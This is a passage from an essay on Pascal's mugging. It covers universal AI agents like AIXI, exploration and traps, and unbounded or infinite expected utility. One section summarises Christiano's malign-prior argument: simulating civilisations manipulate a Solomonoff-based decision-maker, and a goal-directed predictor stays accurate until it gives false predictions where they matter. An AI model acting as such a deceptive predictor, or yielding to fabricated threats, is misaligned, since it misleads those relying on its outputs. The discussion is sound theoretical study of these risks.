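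Leike and Hutter give an example in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each digit of a binary sequence that it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third digit right, an agent with a dogmatic prior for π earns a third on average, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at this task. Once it has learned that π's next guess will be wrong, it expects no reward from following π, so it loses nothing by trying the other digit. Leike and Hutter call such an agent too "hedonistic" for any threat of hell to deter it. But not caring about the future is a serious drawback, and it would not help against an immediate punishment.

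### Is the prior too contrived?

Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the universal computers behind such priors "unnatural". On such a computer, the program for hell is very short, so the complexity prior gives it a large weight. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the usual defence for prediction, which is that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. That defence fails for an untested action because the reasoner gets no data about it.

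One could try to exclude strange computers by requiring that they and some trusted computer can imitate each other with short programs. Leike and Hutter calculate that a dogmatic computer can imitate the trusted one with −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 4 bits when ε = 0.1. For the trusted computer to imitate the dogmatic one, the program has to describe π and ε, and "always pay" takes little space to describe. The requirement would therefore exclude few simple dogmas, and someone would still have to choose the trusted computer. Leike and Hutter also mention Markus Müller's attempt to avoid that choice by ranking universal computers by how easily they simulate one another. He found that no stable ranking of this kind exists.

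Still, the objection that the prior is contrived is a good reply as long as losses are limited. Suppose a more ordinary prior gives a weight of one in a million to a world where those who refuse go to hell. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent will give up at most a millionth of a unit to avoid that risk, so it refuses any serious demand.

If losses can be as large as 10¹² units, however, the same weight gives refusing an expected loss of a million units. The agent therefore pays, and even a billion payments don't lower the weight. They do refute the opposite hypothesis, that everyone who pays is sent to hell, so it can no longer offset the first, though the two might have balanced at the start. An agent with bounded losses pays only if its prior is contrived, but an ordinary prior may be enough if losses are unbounded.

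### Learning by trying

The obvious remedy is to make the agent experiment. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The agent picks one environment at random according to its posterior probabilities. It then acts as if that environment were certainly the real one, for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, and picks again.

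With the dogmatic prior above, the agent would pick hell 91% of the time and obey π. The other 9% of the time, it would pick another environment and depart from π if the best policy there does. The chance of picking hell fifty times in a row is below 1%. Once the agent has departed from π and earned any reward, it never picks that hell again.

Leike and colleagues prove that in every environment the prior covers, the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best possible value shrinks to zero. The true environment always keeps some posterior probability, so the agent keeps returning to that hypothesis and testing the policy that would be best if it were true. An agent that only maximises expected reward has no such guarantee, because it may never explore enough to overcome the bias in its prior.

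Under Thompson sampling, the size of a threat also doesn't affect how often the agent gives in. If the mugger's story is a separate hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion, the agent acts on it about once in a trillion picks, whether the threat is 10¹² units or 3^^^^3 lives. But the agent is then no longer maximising expected utility, the rule that caused the problem. Thompson sampling also gives no protection if the small chance of punishment is part of the environment the agent picks, as with the machine triggered by radioactive decay.

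A mugger is another agent, and more recent work extends the method to worlds that contain other agents. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, consider players who know neither the rules of the game nor one another's strategies. If they all use Thompson sampling, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. Wyeth and colleagues also prove convergence for ordinary Bayesian players who repeatedly play a game they already know, but these players can't suspect a hidden hell because they know the payoffs in advance.

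### When a mistake is permanent

Experiments are a good way for an agent to learn, provided it survives them. Leike warns in his thesis that exploring gives up rewards the agent could have now and may lead it into traps it cannot leave. Thompson sampling also guarantees that the average reward per step the agent loses by not knowing the true environment shrinks to zero, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. If the mugger's threat is real and the punishment lasts forever, the agent cannot recover from even one refusal, so the guarantee does not apply.

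The theorem about the shrinking gap doesn't require this condition, but only because it compares the agent with the best policy available from the agent's current position. Every action in hell earns zero, so an agent there is already doing as well as it can.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that is certain to approach optimal performance in every computable environment. They show that if no course of action in the real world leads to nearly perfect rewards for ever, then with probability 1 the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to destroy itself. For an advanced agent, becoming unable to destroy itself would mean losing most of its abilities.

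The proof reverses the dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent has tried something dangerous a hundred times and decides never to do it again. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen, but gives perfect rewards for ever after the hundred-and-first attempt. To be sure of doing well in that world, the agent has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further attempt. If each attempt has at least a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. That chance falls towards zero as the attempts continue.

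Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth it. They draw on the childhood experience of one of the three, who wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

They illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that always earns 0.5 and a doubtful one that earns nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come and a 25% chance that it has already come. Each step counts for a tenth less than the one before. At the start, the agent should try the doubtful action once, because doing so is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the safe action. If it tries at step 100 and earns nothing, a further attempt is worth less than 0.46, so it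 should stop, even though stopping might be a mistake that it will never discover.

I think this is also the right way to see the victim's problem. Refusing once as an experiment is sensible if the worst outcome is a beating. If the worst outcome is eternal punishment, the victim has to decide whether the experiment is worth the risk before having the evidence it would provide, using only a prior and whatever indirect evidence is available.

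Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more, and the probability that it does so falls to zero over time. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. A mentor who sometimes refuses muggers could teach Mentee that refusing is harmless. But if the mentor always pays, Mentee has no more evidence about refusing than an agent that always paid on its own.

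### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI is separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is running him. Real agents are embedded, meaning that the same physical laws govern them and everything around them. One might hope that an agent that understood it was embedded would be less easily swayed by threats.

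*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) suggests the opposite. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so an action can be evidence about what kind of world they live in. Such an agent might think that refusing would cause no punishment but would be a sign that it lives in a world with low rewards. It would then avoid refusing, as someone might avoid a medical test for fear of bad news, and would never find out that the sign was unreliable.

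Meulemans and colleagues also prove a more general result than Leike and Hutter's. For any world and any fixed set of policies, each agent can have beliefs that make its policy its best choice and that its experience will never contradict. Learning alone therefore can't guarantee good behaviour, even for an agent that predicts its own path perfectly. They think methods such as Thompson sampling could help, but regard how to explore without disaster as an open problem.

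### Worlds run by simulators

The hypothesis that leaving policy π leads to hell is one of many that fit all past data and differ from the ordinary picture only at a point that nobody has observed. The agent can test some of these just by waiting, such as the hypothesis that the laws of nature will change next Tuesday. Others depend on what the agent does, and it can avoid testing them for ever. For any policy, Leike and Hutter construct "buddy environments", which reward that policy for ever and punish some rival policy. Such environments exist for refusing to pay the mugger as well as for paying, so the agent's choice depends on how much weight the prior gives to each.

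One member of the family is the story Yudkowsky's mugger tells, in which somebody outside our world is running it as a simulation. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, argued that the complexity prior may give such stories a lot of weight. The forum post *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* explains his argument with two imaginary universes. In Predictoria, someone uses the complexity prior to make decisions. Adversaria has simple laws, and a civilisation evolves there that wants to influence other universes. The civilisation runs many simulations of Predictoria and interferes in them just after important decisions. The decision-maker can't tell whether they are in one of these simulations, so they may start doing what they think the simulators want.

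One would expect the prior to penalise such an elaborate story. Wei Dai, whose reply the post quotes, compares the lengths of the two programs:

- real Predictoria = laws of physics + starting conditions + location of the planet
- simulated Predictoria = laws of physics + Adversaria's starting conditions + location of the simulation

The program for the simulation doesn't have to describe the simulators, because they evolve when it runs. If this program is about as long as the one for the real version and Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, the simulated versions together far outweigh the real one. Dai adds that the simulators can abandon a copy after interfering with it and restart from an untouched one, so the total weight of the simulated versions doesn't have to fall over time.

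According to the post, the simulators have a further advantage. An ordinary physical theory needs extra bits to specify that the observations come from a brain or a robot and not from a dust cloud or the inside of a star. Adversaria simulates only decision-makers, so its program doesn't have to specify much of this separately. A person already knows that whoever is reasoning about the universe must be somewhere inside it. The complexity prior lacks this knowledge, for the same reason that AIXI resembles a video-game player.

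However, Adversaria has to meet many conditions. Its laws must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve in it fairly early, because a very late date takes many bits to specify. Its inhabitants need vast computing power and a strong wish to influence universes they will never visit. The decision-maker in Predictoria must also be able to work out what those inhabitants want. The moments when they interfere need short descriptions too, and fewer than 1,024 descriptions are shorter than 10 bits. Such moments must therefore become rare, and the agent should eventually learn that it is not in this kind of simulation, though perhaps only after many years. The post compares the argument to intelligent design and concludes that the prior is probably not malign "in practice". That seems fair, but it rests on guesses about program lengths that nobody has calculated.

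Some replies to the post discussed whether the agent could protect itself. One commenter suggested that it could refuse to do what simulators want, which would leave them no reason to simulate it. Another objected that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can choose anything, and that those beliefs would already include the simulators.

A different commenter found reassurance in the limit on Solomonoff induction's total error, which also holds for a version that considers only short, fast programs. The reply was that a program with goals of its own could predict perfectly for any length of time, then make false predictions only when they mattered, or only about actions the agent was unlikely to take. I think the reply is correct, because the limit applies to errors about what the agent observes. A false prediction about the consequences of refusing adds nothing to the total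 until the agent refuses.

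## Why the expected loss can stay undefined after any amount of data

So far the victim has weighed one threat at a time, paying when Δ × N > c. An open-minded agent, however, gives every possible hell and simulator some tiny probability before anyone threatens it. Its expected utility is a sum over all these hypotheses, and because there are infinitely many of them, the sum may have no total.

### A game with no fair price

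The simplest case is a gambling game, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, then pays the player $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected payment is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum eventually passes any number, so an agent that values each dollar equally should pay any finite amount to play. Yet every possible prize is finite, and three times out of four the player wins $4 or less. The sum has no limit because the prizes grow so fast. If the game paid 1.9ⁿ dollars instead, each term would be 0.95 times the one before, and the total would be $19.

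Even a small chance of playing causes the same problem. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that handing five dollars to a stranger will start a St Petersburg game with prizes in units of utility. Each term in the sum shrinks to a trillionth of its original size, but there are infinitely many equal terms, so the sum is still not finite. An open-minded agent cannot give this hypothesis a probability of zero, and it can imagine the same consequence for any other action. Open-mindedness therefore conflicts with the need to act on expected utilities.

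One proposed compromise is to give the game a range of probabilities, say from zero to one in a trillion. The agent then doesn't rule the game out, because the range includes positive probabilities, and it can still calculate an expected loss by using zero. But it needs a reason to act on zero, since doing so means ignoring the game.

Games that mix gains and losses are worse, because the sum that should give the expected value can depend on the order of its terms. Nover and Hájek's *Vexing expectations* describes the Pasadena game, in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each payment by its probability gives the series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which adds up to about 0.69 in that order. Taking two losses after each gain rearranges the same terms as 1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − ⅙ − ⅛ + …, which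 adds up to about 0.35. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity. Nothing in the game makes one order the right one, so it has no expected value.

### De Blanc's proof

One might suspect that these games are too artificial to matter. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the problem arises for a very wide class of agents. He represents the environment as an unknown rule that turns each input, standing for an action, into an output, standing for its result. Inputs and outputs are whole numbers. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs and is considering one it has never tried, such as refusing a mugger. The proof makes three assumptions:

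- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the outputs it has seen.
- These probabilities have a computable floor. From the text of a program, one can calculate a positive number that the probability of the program's rule does not fall below.
- The agent's utility is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some computable function that is also unbounded.

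The complexity prior satisfies the second assumption, because the length of any program for a rule immediately gives a floor for the rule's weight.

The proof begins with a sequence R that grows so fast that no computable function can stay above it. To define R(x), we number all possible programs and run the first x of them on the untested input. Some will run forever, and R(x) is the largest number that any of the others prints. R is a relative of the "busy beaver" numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

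To see why, suppose that some computable function F were always larger than R. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, we can write a program that uses its own number in the list, p, to compute and print F(p). This program is among those used to define R(p), so R(p) must be at least F(p), which contradicts the supposition. The same argument rules out any computable function that R exceeds only finitely often, because adding a large enough constant would make that function always larger than R. R therefore exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

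De Blanc then turns each program that prints a number into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis is a rule that gives the known output for every tested input. For any other input, it gives an output whose utility has an absolute value at least as large as the printed number. In the mugger's case, one such hypothesis is that everything has happened as the agent remembers, but refusing will now bring a loss at least as large as the printed number.

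The last step compares the sizes of these losses with their probabilities. Let q(x) be a number large enough that each hypothesis built from the first x programs has a probability of at least 1/q(x). Because the floor is computable, q can be a computable function too, so R(x) is at least as large as q(x) for infinitely many values of x. Each time, the program that printed R(x) gives a hypothesis for which

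probability × size of utility ≥ (1/q(x)) × R(x) ≥ 1.

The expected utility of the untested input is a sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more. It doesn't converge, because a sum can converge only if its terms shrink towards zero. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The theorem still holds if the prior penalises long programs much more harshly than the complexity prior does, as long as the penalty is computable. For example, a prior might divide the weight of the nth program by 3^^n, but R still overtakes that penalty because it is computable. A prior whose weights shrink as the stakes grow can avoid the result, but only if no positive computable function bounds those weights from below.

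### Choosing between whole futures

In this model, a tested input always produces the same output, so an agent that had always paid muggers could keep paying and know exactly what it would get. The agent loses this certainty in a later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), where it acts and observes at every step forever. It has to choose a policy, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions, so even a policy of always paying has a future that nobody has tested.

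Under similar assumptions about the prior, de Blanc shows that the following holds for every policy, after any finite history:

| Utility, given what the agent has already seen | Expected utility of every policy |
|---|---|
| Unbounded above | +∞ or undefined |
| Unbounded below | −∞ or undefined |
| Unbounded in both directions | Undefined |

The last row follows from the other two, because no value can be both +∞ and −∞.

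The difference in expected loss between paying and refusing, which was all that mattered with a single threat, is also undefined. The divergent parts cancel for hypotheses on which the agent's choice makes no difference. But de Blanc's method also yields hypotheses on which refusing brings larger and larger losses while paying has its ordinary result, and others with the roles reversed. The sum of the differences then has infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1, so it has no total.

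### What a long record changes

Return to the agent that has refused a billion muggers without being punished. For each whole number m, it can consider the hypothesis that muggers ignore the first billion refusals and punish the next with a loss of 3^^m. All these hypotheses predict the agent's record perfectly. By Bayes' rule,

posterior = prior × 1 / (probability of the record),

and since the probability of the record is at most 1, the posterior is at least as large as the prior. The record has eliminated many rival hypotheses, and the survivors share their weight. De Blanc's 2009 proof uses exactly this step.

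Evidence against the whole family would not help much. Even if it made each of these hypotheses 10¹⁰⁰ times less probable, it would only multiply every term of a divergent sum by the same positive number, and the sum would still diverge.

If the agent refuses again and nothing happens, that result rules out the entire family. But in another family the punishment comes one refusal later, and its programs need few extra bits, if any. The probability of punishment can therefore fall towards zero, as the convergence theorems imply, while the expected loss stays undefined at every step. The theorems bound the agent's errors about probabilities, but calculating the expected loss multiplies those errors by unbounded values.

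### Caring about more than perceptions

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid an undefined expectation. The agent could have a bounded utility function, which he thinks may be the simplest remedy. It could consider fewer hypotheses, though it might then exclude the true one. It could have a utility function that no computer can calculate, or one that depends on something other than its perceptions.

His example of an uncomputable utility function is the Kolmogorov complexity of everything the agent perceives, which is unbounded but, he states, has a finite expected value. That is true for the example prior in his paper, which halves the weight with each successive program in a numbered list. The complexity prior halves the weight only with each extra bit of program length, and there are many programs of each length. Under that prior, the sum for the expected value includes terms of roughly 1/(n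 log n) for every whole number n, and these add up to infinity. Whether the expected value is finite therefore depends on the prior as well as the utility function.

The assumption that utility depends only on perceptions is more important. De Blanc calls it perhaps the most questionable in the paper, and compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens people outside our simulation, whose deaths the victim would never see, so strictly speaking the 2009 theorem doesn't cover a victim who cares about them.

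An unfinished note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, tries to extend the result to such a victim. It describes a universe whose program contains a list of everything the agent has observed so far. The program then calculates m^^^m for some number m and simulates that many long, happy human lives. The list may be enormous, but its length, C bits, does not depend on m. Specifying m takes about log₂ m more bits, so the universe's prior weight is about 2⁻ᶜ/m.

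If each life adds the same value, the terms of the expected utility are proportional to m^^^m/m. For m = 2, this ratio is only 4/2. For m = 3, it is a third of 3^^^3, which is so large that no realistic value of C makes any difference.

This argument depends on counting identical lives separately, so someone who thinks a second copy of the same life adds nothing can reject it. It also divides the program into a "real" universe and a workspace for calculations. The note suggests extending the argument to other utility functions by having the program search for universes of provably high value, provided the search doesn't itself simulate suffering. It leaves open whether a leverage penalty would block the argument. The argument is therefore a plausible but unproven extension of de Blanc's result.

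### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A similar problem can arise in ordinary statistics, without a mugger or simulators. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) asked how much consumption people should give up today for one extra guaranteed unit in the distant future. The answer depends on expected marginal utility, the average value of that extra unit across all possible futures. In a common model, halving future consumption makes the extra unit four times as valuable, so very poor futures count heavily in the average.

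Suppose that the growth of consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale, follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If we know s, the expected value of the extra unit is finite. With average growth of zero and no discounting of the future, it is e^(2s²).

If we don't know s, we have to estimate it from past data and average over its possible values. Weitzman uses a standard "uninformative" prior, one that gives the same answers whatever unit we measure in. After a finite number of observations, the probability of a very large s falls only as a power of s, such as 1/s³⁰. Going from s = 10 to s = 20 then divides the probability by about a billion, but multiplies the value of the extra unit by more than 10²⁶⁰. The average is infinite because the value grows exponentially. More observations would raise the power from 30 to 300 or 3,000, but at large enough s the value would still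 grow faster than the probability falls.

The agent's predictions show the same effect. When s is unknown, they follow a Student-t distribution, which is close to normal near the middle but has tails that shrink much more slowly. A result at least ten estimated standard deviations below the mean has a probability of about 10⁻²³ under a normal distribution, but about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ under a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom. Weitzman's explanation is that samples contain few extreme events, so they are little help in estimating how often such events happen.

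To avoid the infinity, Weitzman gives consumption a lower limit, which he derives from how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If society values its survival at 100 times a year's consumption per person, the limit is 1% of present consumption, and at 1,000 times it is 0.1%. His "dismal theorem" is that, for any fixed amount of data, the expected value of the extra unit of consumption grows without bound as the value placed on survival increases. If the limit on consumption is held fixed, that expected value converges on the true figure as data accumulate. Similarly, for any fixed record of unpunished refusals, a mugger who can always raise the threat can make the expected loss grow without bound.

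### Replies to the dismal theorem

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objects that the theorem needs utility to fall to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a utility function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting Earth were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Real societies don't behave like this, and he suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

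Nordhaus also shows that fat tails alone do not make expected utility minus infinity. Utility must also fall fast enough, as outcomes get worse, to outweigh their shrinking probability. Suppose that the probability density of very low consumption x is proportional to xᵏ, and that utility is proportional to −1/x^(α−1), where a larger α means stronger aversion to risk. Expected utility is finite if α is less than k + 2. For example, it is finite when α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but minus infinity when α = 3.5 and k = 1.

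*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner 2013) reviews another objection, made by John Horowitz and Andreas Lange and by Larry Karp. They argue that the first guaranteed unit saved may be infinitely valuable because it rules out a future with nothing, but the next unit has a finite value, so the best amount to save is still less than everything. Millner replies that climate policy can't guarantee anything. If even large sacrifices leave a fat-tailed risk of ruin, the total loss can remain infinite under every policy.

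The choice of prior is also open to dispute. Millner points out that another standard method, maximum entropy, gives s a prior that falls exponentially, and he says this makes the tails thin. They are thinner than Weitzman's, but in the normal case the average is still infinite, because an exponentially falling weight such as e⁻ˢ shrinks much more slowly than e^(2s²) grows. For the average to be finite, the weight would have to fall roughly as fast as e^(−2s²), and a finite sample cannot establish that it does.

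*Testing the dismal theorem* estimates how fat the tails are in three climate-economy models' distributions of the cost of carbon emissions. Two of the models do not support the theorem, and the third does when its discount rate is low. This is useful evidence about those models, but any estimate from a finite sample assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the largest sampled values.

Millner finds the objection to the utility function the most convincing. He cites Kenneth Arrow's 1974 result that expected utility exists for every gamble with a finite expected payoff, however fat its tails, if utility has a lower limit and rises with consumption, and each extra unit of consumption adds no more utility than the last.

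But a society's total utility may be unbounded even if each person's utility is bounded. In Millner's example, the utility of consuming x is −(v + x)^(−φ), where φ measures a person's aversion to risk. With v = 0.1, everyone's utility is finite even at zero consumption. But if φ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 across the population, total utility becomes minus infinity once everyone's consumption falls below about 27% of its present level, because of a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people.

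In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a reply to Nordhaus's earlier criticism, Weitzman agrees that a limit on losses would remove the infinity. But he objects that the answer may then depend heavily on where one puts the limit, and past data provide little guidance on that. Nordhaus seems right about which assumption produces the infinity, and Weitzman seems right that a finite limit still leaves a difficult choice about how bad the worst outcome is.

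### What an agent should do without an expected utility

Undefined expected utilities do not favour paying the mugger. Bostrom's Pascal hands over his wallet because he adds only one strange hypothesis to an otherwise ordinary calculation. If he included all the others, the expected utilities of paying and refusing would both be undefined. If both were instead minus infinity, they would be equal, and he would still have no reason to pay.

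Suppose the agent considers a series of hypotheses, starting with m = 3, each half as probable as the one before. Hypothesis m threatens a loss of 3^^m, for refusing if m is odd and for paying if m is even. Weighted by its probability, each loss is larger than all the earlier ones combined. The agent will therefore pay if it stops adding hypotheses at an odd m and refuse if it stops at an even m. Giving in to the mugger amounts to stopping at his hypothesis, and the theory provides no reason to stop there.

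Nover and Hájek say that decision theory gives no verdict on the Pasadena game. *Putting Expectations in Order* argues instead that the theory gives several conflicting verdicts, because adding the terms in a different order gives a different total. Either way, the agent gets no usable advice. If every action might lead to one of these enormous outcomes, the theory can't guide ordinary decisions either, such as whether to look before crossing the road.

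The agent could assign values to its options without calculating them. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2008) report a proof by Terrence Fine that the standard axioms of decision theory allow any finite value for the Pasadena game. The axioms also allow someone to prefer it to the Altadena game, which pays a dollar more for every possible sequence of coin flips. An extra rule that an option is better if it does better in every case would forbid that preference, but it would not settle whether to pay the mugger, because paying does better on some hypotheses and refusing does better on others.

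## Infinite punishment and opposing possibilities

De Blanc's agent has undefined expected utilities because it adds up infinitely many hypotheses, each involving a finite loss. If the mugger threatens eternal hell, a single hypothesis can cause trouble. Suppose hell is worse than any finite loss, so N = ∞. The rule is to pay when Δ × N > c. Any positive Δ multiplied by infinity is infinite, so the agent should pay any finite price the mugger asks.

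When the threatened punishment is infinite, learning no longer helps by making Δ smaller. If hell would begin at once, an unpunished refusal counts as evidence against the threat. The agent that gave half of its prior to "never" then puts the chance of punishment at about 10⁻¹⁸ after a billion refusals and 10⁻²⁴ after a trillion. The extra refusals let it resist finite threats a million times larger, but they make no difference to a threat of hell, because only a probability of exactly zero would.

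Hájek and Jackson picture a dial that sets the chance of salvation, and a similar dial could set the chance of hell. If hell is infinitely bad, turning the dial down never reaches a chance exactly as bad as losing a dollar. Every positive chance of hell is worse than losing the dollar, and the outcome jumps to being better only when the chance reaches zero. The standard axioms of expected utility rule out such jumps, so the philosopher Richard Jeffrey placed Pascal's wager outside the theory's scope.

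The victim could also deny that any punishment is infinitely bad. Bostrom (2011) observes in *Infinite Ethics* that if most people reject Pascal's wager after thinking it over, this may simply show that they don't want heaven infinitely much. A victim can likewise say that they don't fear hell infinitely much. But someone who judges an outcome by adding up the harm to everyone in it can't give this reply to every threat. If a mugger threatened infinitely many people with a day of pain each, they would have to count the total harm as infinite.

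### Why all the options tie

Infinite utilities also create a problem for the mugger. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) develops an objection that Antony Duff raised in 1986. Strategies other than wagering for God also have infinite expected utility, contrary to what Pascal assumed. For example, someone could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this "mixed strategy" has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. The same is true of wagering for God only if a lottery ticket wins, or only if a meteor tunnels through a mountain by a quantum fluke.

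Someone who ignores the argument and goes for a beer also has some chance of ending up a believer, so having the beer has infinite expected utility too. An open-minded agent has to accept that the same is true of everything it might do, so, as Hájek points out, no action has higher expected utility than any other.

With hell in place of heaven, it is the worst. A victim who decides to pay may still change his mind, refuse the next mugger, or meet a punisher who despises people who pay. An open-minded agent gives each of these some probability of ending in hell, so q(pay) is above zero as well:

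- expected utility of paying = −c − q(pay) × ∞ = −∞
- expected utility of refusing = −q(refuse) × ∞ = −∞

The two options tie, no matter how much the probabilities differ. The rule Δ × N > c came from subtracting one expected utility from the other, which here gives ∞ − ∞, an undefined quantity. The argument for paying at any price therefore fails, as does every argument for doing anything else.

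Few people would accept the tie. Anyone choosing between a 10% and a 90% chance of hell would take the 10%, and Hájek and Jackson report a similar example about heaven. The symbol ∞ seems too crude to express a preference that everyone has.

### Comparing the chances of hell first

The simplest repair is to choose the option with the lowest chance of hell and consider everything else only to break ties. George Schlesinger proposed a rule like this for Pascal's wager. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Roy Sorensen objected that the rule is ad hoc, and Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, gave it a better foundation.

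Hájek has a version in which each option gets two values, a "heavenly" one and an "earthly" one, and the heavenly value always counts first, as the first letter does when one looks up a word in a dictionary. Here is the same idea applied to hell:

| Option | Chance of hell | Sure finite loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 3 in a trillion | 0 |
| Pay | 1 in a trillion | 1 unit |
| Pay, then give up everything else | 0.999999 in a trillion | 1 billion units |

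The agent chooses the last option, giving up a billion units to lower its chance of hell by one in 10¹⁸. It would give up the same amount to lower that chance by one in 10¹⁰⁰. The third column would matter only if the options carried exactly the same chance of hell.

The punishment doesn't have to be severe, provided it never ends. In another of Hájek's versions, the value of an outcome is its average value per day over infinite time. Eighty years of agony followed by nothing averages zero, and a pinprick every day forever averages slightly less than zero. By this measure, the eighty years of agony are better than any ordinary chance of the pinpricks.

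### Infinite numbers that obey arithmetic

Other repairs replace ∞ with infinite numbers that one can add, subtract and multiply. John Conway's surreal numbers follow the usual rules of arithmetic and include ω, which is larger than every ordinary number, as well as ω − 1, ω/2 and 1/ω. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) use them to compare three coins that bring heaven on heads and hell on tails. The coins land heads 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With ordinary infinities, the expected value of every toss is undefined. If heaven is worth ω and hell −ω, the expected values are 0.8ω, 0 and −0.8ω, which ranks the coins in the intuitive order.

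Suppose three in a trillion of those who refuse go to hell, and one in a trillion of those who pay. Refusing then has an expected utility of −3ω/10¹², and paying has −ω/10¹² − c. Paying is better by 2ω/10¹² − c, which is infinite for any finite c, so the options no longer tie and the agent will again pay any finite price.

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, builds infinite values out of finite parts using the hyperreal numbers, which mathematicians construct from infinite sequences of ordinary numbers. If hell does 1 unit of harm a day, the running total is 1, 2, 3, …, and this sequence represents an infinite number Ord writes as ω. At 2 units a day, the sequence is 2, 4, 6, …, or 2ω. If the 1-unit punishment starts a day late, it is 0, 1, 2, …, or ω − 1. A one in a million chance of the first hell is exactly a millionth as bad as the certainty of it, which is how Ord answers Hájek's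 objection.

Ord lists several limits of the method. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at enough positions, and a mathematical object called a free ultrafilter determines which sets of positions are enough. Nobody can specify a free ultrafilter completely. The choice of ultrafilter often makes no difference, but 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … comes to about ω/2 on some and −ω/2 on others. Ord prefers to call it indeterminate whether this sum is positive. The method would likewise leave it indeterminate whether an agent should pay if the agent's hypotheses alternate between ever larger losses for refusing and for paying.

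The method also doesn't determine the value of an infinite harm with no finite parts, such as a single infinitely bad moment. Ord says his theory is still "fanatical", because any ordinary chance of an infinite value outweighs every finite value. His best guess at a solution is that there are limits on what morality can demand, so people may sometimes choose an option that is not the best. This might excuse someone who won't give up everything for a tiny chance of saving infinitely many strangers, but it is less helpful to a victim who only wants to do what is best for himself.

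### How finite stakes lead to the same place

It is hard for an agent to avoid these problems by never giving anything an infinite value, because of a result in Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). They call an agent reckless if it prefers an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite gain to any sure finite good. They prove that such an agent must also prefer any chance of an infinite gain to any sure finite good. They add that similar problems arise for losses, where a reckless agent accepts any sure loss to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.

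For losses, the proof has three steps. Suppose the agent can either lose c for certain or take a probability p of hell.

1. Because the agent is reckless, there is some finite loss y such that it would rather lose c for certain than take a probability p of losing y.
2. Hell is worse than losing y, so a probability p of hell is at least as bad as the same probability of losing y.
3. The agent would therefore rather lose c than take a probability p of hell.

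This argument needs only recklessness, consistent preferences, and the principle that an option is at least as bad as another if it turns out at least as badly in every case. It doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility or use the number −∞. Anyone who pays Yudkowsky's mugger because no finite threat is too large to count should therefore also give up any finite amount to avoid the slightest chance of hell. Avoiding this conclusion means rejecting recklessness, usually by bounding utility, which has drawbacks of its own.

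Beckstead and Thomas add the assumption that one option is better than another if it is at least as good when some event happens and better when it doesn't. They show that a reckless agent then always prefers the higher chance of an infinite gain, whatever finite goods it has to give up. Such an agent behaves like one that compares the chances of hell first.

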